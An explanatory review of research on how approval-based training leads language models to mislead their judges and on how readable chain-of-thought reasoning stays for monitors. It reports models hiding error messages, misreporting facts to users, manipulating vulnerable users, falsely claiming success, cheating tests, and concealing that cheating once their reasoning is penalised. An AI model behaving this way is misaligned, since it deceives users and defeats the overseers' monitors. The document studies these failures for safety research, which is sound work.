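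This is a reasonable defence of the reward model's limited view, since overseers often approve work without reading everything behind it, and the study's own evaluators had time for only about a fifth of the text. It is a weaker defence of cutting the text for the model being trained, because a busy overseer doesn't prevent the model from reading the whole story, and a developer who wanted right answers would try to supply it. The paper also called its training "standard, innocuous practices" without mentioning either restriction, so readers couldn't tell how much the result depended on them.

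The missing text may also explain why a method for detecting bad behaviour from a model's internal activity did little better than chance when Wen and colleagues tested it on the RLHF models. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write faulty code when its input contained a trigger. Wen and colleagues concluded that unintentionally misleading behaviour may differ from the deliberately planted kind. Alternatively, the RLHF models may often have had no internal sign that they were wrong, because they lacked the information needed to identify the error.

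Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strongly it affects models trained on the judgements of paid annotators. Fluri has since co-written *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which calls for stronger evidence in studies of this kind. The original experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, but better evidence that a model will learn to mislead its judges when they can't check its work and it has no easier way to raise its score. Legibility is meant to help judges check that work.

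### Hiding the error message

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens when a person judges a model's work after seeing only part of it. In their example, an assistant installs software for a user and can keep error messages out of the log by discarding them. A clean log could mean that the installation worked or that the assistant hid a failure.

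Suppose a working installation is worth 10 to the user, a failed one 0, and half of all attempts fail. A user who sees a clean log thinks there is a 90% chance the installation worked, and so rates it 9.

| Assistant | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Average rating | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Hides errors | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

By hiding errors, the assistant doubles its rating without completing any more installations. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

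Lang and colleagues also describe a second fault, overjustification, in which the model gives up real value to make a better impression. The honest assistant's successes are worth 10 but are rated only 9, because the user suspects that some clean logs hide failures. Printing a long log that proves the installation worked would raise the rating to 9.5, but the added delay and clutter would lower the true value to 9.5. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the person, a policy that maximises approval but isn't truly the best must show at least one of the two faults.

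In this example the person only rates the work, so effort that goes into reassuring them is wasted. By contrast, a robot's detour to make its goal clear can be worthwhile when a teammate acts on that information.

The user's rating depends as much on their beliefs about the assistant as on the log. If the user knew that this assistant always hid its errors and that half of its attempts failed, they would rate a clean log 5, its true average value, and the assistant would gain nothing by hiding errors. Lang and colleagues show that this holds generally for an ideal reasoner who knows the model's policy exactly. Real overseers have to infer the policy from what they see, here a series of clean logs.

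### Models that had the facts

If a model misleads people only because it can't do the task, then better models and longer inputs should solve most of the problem. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a case in which the model had the facts. "Bullshit" here means speech that is indifferent to the truth, as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it. An assistant helped users shop, and the users could see only the prices for themselves. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest item had a feature the user wanted, then compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

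| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the item had it, before | Claimed the item had it, after |
|---|---|---|
| The item has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Another language model classified the claims. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the assistant represented as true, measuring the probability it gave to each answer. These estimates changed much less than its claims, so the training seems to have weakened the link between what the model represented as true and what it told the user. This is stronger evidence than the reading experiment that training for approval can teach a model to misreport what it represents as true. But the model was small and old, and the reward was users' immediate satisfaction rather than the judgement of annotators employed to assess correctness.

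That difference matters to Chandna and colleagues, who accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in deployed products. Carroll had already studied such feedback in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024). Models trained on simulated users' ratings reliably learned to manipulate users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. At that rate, an overseer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

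Training a model against a listener who is hard to persuade may not be safer. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training two Qwen3 models to change the beliefs of a simulated listener. With a stubborn listener, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six over 100 training steps. By the end, nearly every game with the stubborn listener involved false information, compared with 73% with a neutral one. The listener's resistance apparently increased the pressure to invent evidence.

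Studies with real people confirm separate parts of this process. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers built a reward model that predicted how much people's beliefs would change in conversation, and chatbots became more persuasive when they used it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that people answering a quiz scored 55.1% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for wrong answers, 15.1 points below people who worked alone. Human persuaders lowered scores by 7.8 points. The researchers had told Claude to argue for those answers, so although the result shows that such a model can mislead people, it doesn't show that RLHF teaches it to.

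None of these later studies combines training a current model on annotators' approval, having people judge its answers, and checking those judgments against known correct answers. A replication would need to do all three and give the model everything it needs to answer correctly. Varying only how much the judges can see would then show how much of the gap between approval and correctness comes from their limited view.

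### AI judges have the same weakness

Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of people. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), researchers asked standard AI judges to compare sections of academic papers written by human experts with sections written by GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8. The judges preferred the models' versions in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the setup. If the experts' sections were better, as the researchers assumed, training models to satisfy these judges would teach them to write worse. With grading rules adjusted to favour expert writing, judges preferred the experts' sections on new papers.

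Zhou measured the gap between approval and accuracy on school mathematics, using a hidden answer key. When Zhou trained Qwen3 models with their own judgements of their answers as the reward, the approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Approval did not become inflated when the answer key was the reward instead. Even when three judges from different model families had to agree, they accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers.

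Accuracy was low because Zhou prevented the model from reasoning before it answered. Low accuracy leaves more room for approval to exceed accuracy, since the gap between them can be no larger than the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason, it got about 84% of the problems right, and the gap was less than 9 points. Stronger models therefore leave less room for a gap on any given task, but people also give them harder tasks.

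Human checks may also miss the problem. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. Reward models trained on such unstable labels still looked normal on standard measures.

### Giving the judge something to check

The remedies that work give the judge a way to find out that an answer is wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined how often AI agents claim success after failing at customer-service tasks. For four of the models tested, this happened in roughly 30% to 50% of failures. In telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the result independently, it happened in only 3%. The telecom tasks may have differed in other ways, so the study presents independent checking as a hypothesis for the lower rate.

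An explanation that is easy to follow can still mislead people if it leaves out the reasons to doubt the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which half of the AI's answers were wrong. People accepted more answers when they also saw the AI's reasoning or an explanation given afterwards. The share of misplaced trust was especially high when explanations gave only points in favour of the answer, and lowest when they gave points for and against it.

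Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers even when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit first. However, the judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the model got wrong, because only the model had to answer without reasoning. An overseer who can't solve the problem gains much less from trying it first.

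A critic can help an overseer by pointing to a specific mistake. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger ones' answers to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. The critic could, for example, supply an input on which a program failed. In three of five pairings, including Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6, the share of wrong answers accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points when there was a critic. One critique worked about as well as a longer exchange. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and gave no benefit. The judges in those pairings also did much less checking of their own once they had a critic's opinion to read.

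## When does rewarding clean-looking reasoning make it less informative?

A judge can check more when they can read how a model reached its answer. But rewarding a model for reasoning that looks careful and honest may teach it to write such reasoning without thinking that way, much as Wen and colleagues' models learned to argue convincingly for wrong answers. Whether this happens depends largely on what else earns the model reward. Reasoning becomes less informative when the model loses reward for describing the behaviour that earns it the most reward.

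### Why developers try not to grade it

In March 2025, OpenAI described training an agent on programming tasks that required it to complete some code and make all the tests pass. The agent discovered two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every training environment. Another language model monitored the agent's reasoning as well as its actions and output, and was very good at flagging the cheating.

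OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares monitors more broadly, across 13 evaluations. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict something of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated or relied on a hint. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

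OpenAI's explanation for why the reasoning is so revealing is that ordinary reinforcement learning scores only the result, so the model can write whatever helps it reach a good answer without losing reward for the wording. This is also an argument against grading the reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that this readability may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

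Penalizing reasoning that mentions cheating can backfire. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and cheating always passes. If the monitor deducts 1 point whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the learner scores highest by cheating without mentioning it.

| Behaviour | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
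| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheating, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, cheating earns the same reward whether or not the reasoning mentions it, so the model has no incentive to leave it out. With the penalty, open cheating earns less than an honest attempt, as the developers intended, but unmentioned cheating earns the most. OpenAI found that strong supervision of the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave.

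The penalty is harmful here only because cheating can pass the tests. If the developers fixed the tests to prevent this, the honest attempt would earn the most in both columns. Closing loopholes in the practice environments, as the developers of MiMo-V2.6 did, therefore also removes an incentive for misleading reasoning.

### Aligned, orthogonal or in conflict

In some experiments, models' reasoning stayed readable even though the reward gave them a reason to obscure it. In March 2026, Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah proposed a way to predict, before training starts, whether reasoning will stay readable.

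They split the reward into two parts. The output reward depends only on the final output, for example on whether the code passes its tests. The reasoning reward depends only on the text of the chain of thought, for example on whether a monitor objects to it. In their account, the output reward shapes the computation that the model carries out through its reasoning, because a good result requires the right computation, while the reasoning reward shapes only the text. Whether the reasoning stays informative depends on whether text that earns a high reasoning reward can also describe the computation that earns a high output reward.

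The output reward and the reasoning reward conflict if no accurate account of the learner's computation can earn a high score on both. In the programming example, the learner has to cheat to get a high output reward, but its reasoning gets a high reward only if it doesn't mention the cheating.

The rewards are orthogonal if some text can both earn the reward for the reasoning and reveal what the model plans to do. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of rewarding reasoning written entirely in capital letters. A model that plans to cheat can write its plan in capitals as easily as in lower case, so the reward changes how the reasoning looks without making it less informative.

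The rewards for reasoning and for output are aligned if producing reasoning that scores well requires computation that also improves the output. For example, a grader might penalise flawed steps and reward valid ones. To write a valid derivation, the model has to work one out, which also makes its final answer more likely to be right.

The orthogonal case depends on the assumption that models will reason transparently without being rewarded for it. An accurate text that earns full reward may exist, but the reward doesn't make the model write it. Kaufmann and colleagues rely on the observation that current models tend strongly towards transparent reasoning and usually write down all the critical steps of a difficult problem. They expect this tendency to persist unless a reward works against it.

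The researchers tested the predictions on two tasks. In one, the model had to track a series of coin flips and report the coin's final state, while a monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. In the other, the model had to insert a backdoor, a deliberate security flaw, into code, while the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. They tried several reward pairs on each task, using both full reinforcement learning and in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model adapts to feedback in its prompt without any change to its weights.

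Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. The framework also predicts that aligned rewards improve monitorability, but the main result shows only that they did not reduce it, perhaps because there was little room for improvement.

Conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to satisfy. This could explain why some earlier experiments found no loss of readability, since their training may have been too weak to overcome the models' usual transparency. If so, longer training with the same rewards could still make the reasoning less readable.

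### How short is too short?

In the coin-flip task, one of the conflicting rewards penalized length. This pushed the model to use abbreviations so terse that readers could no longer be sure what they referred to. The model still had to track the coin, but the text that scored well was too short to describe this clearly.

Whether a length penalty conflicts with the output reward depends on how strict the penalty is. Suppose the model must follow 20 flips and needs at least four tokens to state each result clearly, or at least 80 tokens in total. If every trace under 100 tokens gets full marks, the model can cut repetition and still describe each flip, so the rewards are orthogonal. If full marks require fewer than 40 tokens, the rewards are in conflict.

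Real penalties usually increase gradually, so a model can earn part of the reasoning reward while its text is still clear. The framework indicates which rewards will eventually cause trouble, but the level of performance at which it starts is unknown. A developer who sees readable reasoning halfway through training can't conclude that it will stay readable as the reward keeps rising.

Rewards for clean-looking reasoning can also be either orthogonal or in conflict. A reward for tidy formatting is probably orthogonal. A reward for reasoning without wrong turns is in conflict on any problem that the model can solve only by trying several approaches, because an accurate account would include the failures. Such a reward would push the model either to explore less or to leave some of its exploration out of the text. With Kim and Lee's translator, the model doesn't face this choice, because the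 translator writes the clean version separately.

### Grading the answer can change the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) shows that hiding the reasoning from the grader and scoring only the output does not always keep the reasoning informative. Training a model to produce safe-looking outputs can make its reasoning look safe as well, in two ways.

The first is generalisation. The same model writes both the reasoning and the output, so a habit it learns for one may carry over to the other.

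The second arises because the reasoning comes before the output and affects what the model writes next. Safe-looking reasoning may therefore make a safe-looking output more likely, and when that output earns a reward, training reinforces the reasoning too.

In an invented example, a model writes reassuring reasoning half the time and more candid reasoning the other half. Its outputs look safe 90% of the time after reassuring reasoning and 60% of the time after candid reasoning. A grader that sees only the outputs gives 1 point for each one that looks safe, so the average reward is 0.75. Reassuring reasoning therefore has an advantage of +0.15, and candid reasoning −0.15. A policy gradient, which Deep COACH also uses, will make reassuring reasoning more common even though the grader never sees the reasoning.

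This change could be an improvement if the reassuring text reflects safer reasoning, but a monitor reading the text can't easily tell whether the reasoning is better or only sounds better. OpenAI's 2025 evaluation study describes a similar indirect pressure, in which models may reach high rewards more easily if they avoid lines of reasoning that can lead to undesirable outcomes.

The ICLR paper introduces two mitigations for these problems. Together they achieved a Pareto improvement over regular training, improving monitorability or task performance without making the other worse. Developers may therefore be able to reduce this spillover without making the model less capable.

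Spillover also complicates Kaufmann and colleagues' framework. They treat the output reward as shaping the computation and the reasoning reward as shaping the text, but with spillover the output reward changes the text too. A developer who checks only the explicit reasoning reward for conflict could miss pressure from the output reward.

### OpenAI's accidental experiment

OpenAI has a policy against grading the chain of thought when training reasoning models. In 2026, it disclosed that it had accidentally broken this policy. A new automated system had searched past training runs and found graders with access to the reasoning of the models they were scoring. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the small versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but said it could not rule out effects that are harder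 to measure.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research saw an early draft of OpenAI's report and published its assessment of the evidence as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, OpenAI mainly argued that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that its monitorability score was unaffected, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

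The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and estimated that its evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The evidence makes a large effect unlikely, but it does much less to rule out a small effect on something the models rarely write.

Redwood illustrates this with a hypothetical case. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at training tasks. Suppose that in 0.1% of those attempts, the model's reasoning mentioned a goal of gaining power, and that the grader penalized the reasoning only in those cases. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing its reasoning in any other way. A monitorability score based on tests for cheating or the use of hints would hardly change. Even with a direct search, someone would need to read about 3,000 comparable traces without finding such a remark to be 95% confident that the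 rate was below 0.1%.

The comparison of graders can't rule out this case either. OpenAI compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't, and used differently worded versions of the graders that didn't to measure how much scores vary from wording alone. If wording alone makes graders disagree 3% of the time, which Redwood considers plausible, the comparison could miss a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning.

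A tiny share of a huge training run can still be a lot of training. The review puts the affected share in its hypothetical case at 1.5 in 10,000, but 1.5% of 0.1% is 1.5 in 100,000. The larger figure matches the 1% effect. The argument still holds with the corrected figure. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood suggests it might have, the 1% effect would cover about 1.5 billion of them and the 0.1% effect about 150 million.

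OpenAI tested how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of its experiments applied this grading to more samples than it had affected in any released model, and they didn't produce the changes OpenAI was checking for. Redwood found this evidence convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a model might stop making rare, incriminating remarks much sooner than it changes its general tone, and Redwood suggested that OpenAI run similar experiments on rare behaviors of this kind.

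The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed remarks about power-seeking or other worrying goals at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, because the model would have to plan it. The greater loss would be of early evidence that the model had bad goals.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes, possibly on a larger scale. Redwood reports that the reward process could see the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's earlier article, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this problem. OpenAI's later disclosure shows that outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has graded the reasoning, and that the developer may not know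 either.

Redwood warns against focusing only on the small amount of accidental grading of reasoning. Spillover from grading outputs could matter more, and so could training new models on text from older models whose reasoning was already unreliable.

### A gift that depends on the data

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers but doesn't grade the reasoning, can also make reasoning easier to monitor. OpenAI found that monitorability rose early in two of its largest training runs and then changed little. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined when this happens, using two small models and four kinds of training data: mathematics, code, science and instruction following (tasks that explicitly constrain the response).

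The main test adds a hint to a question and measures how well a monitor can tell from the reasoning whether the hint affected the answer. The score is the share of affected answers that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of unaffected answers that it clears, so a monitor that flags every answer scores zero. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% scores 0.60.

The table shows the change in this score, averaged over both models. The early gain is measured from the original model to the best result in the first 300 training steps, and the later gain is measured from that best result.

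| Training data | Early gain | Later gain, up to step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Varied data and instruction-following data worked best. Science data even made the larger model, Qwen3-4B, slightly less monitorable on science questions.

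Some of the early gain may come from picking the best of several scores. If the researchers had tested six versions of a model in the first 300 steps, and each score had a typical random error of 0.05, the best would look about 0.06 better than the original on average even if nothing had changed. That equals the whole gain from science data. Picking the best early score also makes later gains look smaller, because they are measured from a score that may have been high by luck. The larger gains from instruction following are harder to explain this way.

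Adding instruction-following data at the end also seemed to help. Models that trained on the other three kinds of data first and on instruction following afterwards reached the highest scores, 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the smaller model. Models that trained on everything at once scored 0.63 and 0.50. But the two-stage models trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800, so the extra training may have contributed.

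Better performance did not reliably come with better monitorability. Training the smaller model only on instruction following made its reasoning much easier to monitor but substantially reduced its performance on other tasks.

The gains also tended to coincide with lower entropy, or less varied responses. On medical questions, the smaller model's entropy and monitorability correlated at about −0.82. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model becomes easier to monitor partly because it settles on a narrower set of reasoning patterns. A greedy learner is easier to judge for a similar reason, and both may explore less as a result. This evidence is only correlational, and the study did not test whether narrowing the responses alone would improve monitorability.

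### Longer reasoning, shorter limits

Length had opposite effects in two of these studies. OpenAI found that models were more monitorable when they reasoned for longer. Xiong and colleagues found that a longer limit during training made the smaller model less monitorable: its average score fell from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192.

The two results are compatible because OpenAI varied how long a finished model reasoned about a question, while Xiong and colleagues varied how much a model could write during training. They suggest that generous limits encouraged rambling. A limit of 4,096 tokens still leaves plenty of room to explain a mathematics problem, whereas the coin-flip penalty did not leave enough room for an explanation. A moderate limit can therefore make reasoning more informative, even though a severe one can make it less so.

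OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning at length can match a larger one reasoning briefly, and be easier to monitor. The developer has to use more computing or accept a slight loss of capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

Future models may need less written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures of monitorability: how well models perform without a chain of thought, and how well they can control its appearance when they use one. Models that predicted text better before reinforcement learning could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. OpenAI calls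 both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make systems monitorable are already weakening in its pre-release tests.

This trend also limits what Kaufmann and colleagues' framework can predict. The framework mainly covers tasks in which the model does essential work in its written reasoning. If a model can do that work internally, its text can satisfy a conflicting reward without making the task harder.

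### Rewarding informative text directly

Developers could instead reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that does this without a monitor or labels, so the model isn't rewarded for satisfying a judge.

The measure is mutual information, which is how much reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a model is equally likely to answer A or B, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. Reasoning that makes the reader certain of the answer provides the full bit, reasoning that leaves the reader 90% sure provides about 0.53 bits, and reassuring text that fits either answer equally well provides none.

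Bakker and Anwar tested this on three kinds of models that had been deliberately trained to reason in less monitorable ways, including one trained to compress its reasoning. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without that earlier training, the extra training made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

The measure is inherently limited because reasoning can predict an answer without explaining it. A chain of thought that only stated "the answer is B" before the model answered B would also provide the full bit. Someone reading it could tell what the model was about to do but not why.

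### Which steps mattered?

A reader may be unable to tell which parts of a model's reasoning affected its answer, even when nobody has rewarded the reasoning for how it looks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures each step's importance by its advantage, here the change in the model's chance of reaching its final answer once it has written that step. COACH also treats a trainer's feedback as a measure of advantage.

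The researchers estimated this chance by stopping the reasoning after each step and having the model finish it 50 times. If 26 of the 50 attempts reached the original answer when they started just before a step, and 47 of 50 did when they started just after it, the estimate rose from 52% to 94%. The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

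In one geometry solution, the model made two similar remarks about a possible error. The first, that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, made no difference. The second, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, led it to find a wrong sign and raised its chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct, from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to find the consequential steps from the text alone. Fewer than 2% of the steps in the main test were consequential. The best off-the-shelf model scored far below the highest score that measurement uncertainty allowed. Models trained for the task did better, but mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

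| Final answer | Consequential steps among the 0.5% ranked most important | Approximate best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Right | 8–16% | 72% |

Out of 10,000 steps, the trained models would pick 50. About 28 to 30 of these would be consequential if the answers were wrong, but only 4 to 8 if they were right. This may be partly because wrong solutions often go wrong when the model states its final answer, a step that is easy to recognise. The readers were all language models, so the study doesn't show how well people would do.

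A step with no advantage can still be useful. If a model reliably evaluates a logical expression, its chance of success is close to 100% throughout, so no single step raises it much. The steps may still be necessary, and someone checking the answer needs to see them. A high chance of success at the start also doesn't mean that the model could have skipped the reasoning, since each of the 50 attempts included the remaining reasoning.

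A trace can disclose an influence without showing its effect. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 accounts of personal disputes and asked who was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested an answer, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained a consequential step. In the rest, no step made a measurable difference to the answer, including any that mentioned the suggestion. A monitor that checks whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint would count such a mention as a success, even though the model was set to give that answer before it wrote the first step.
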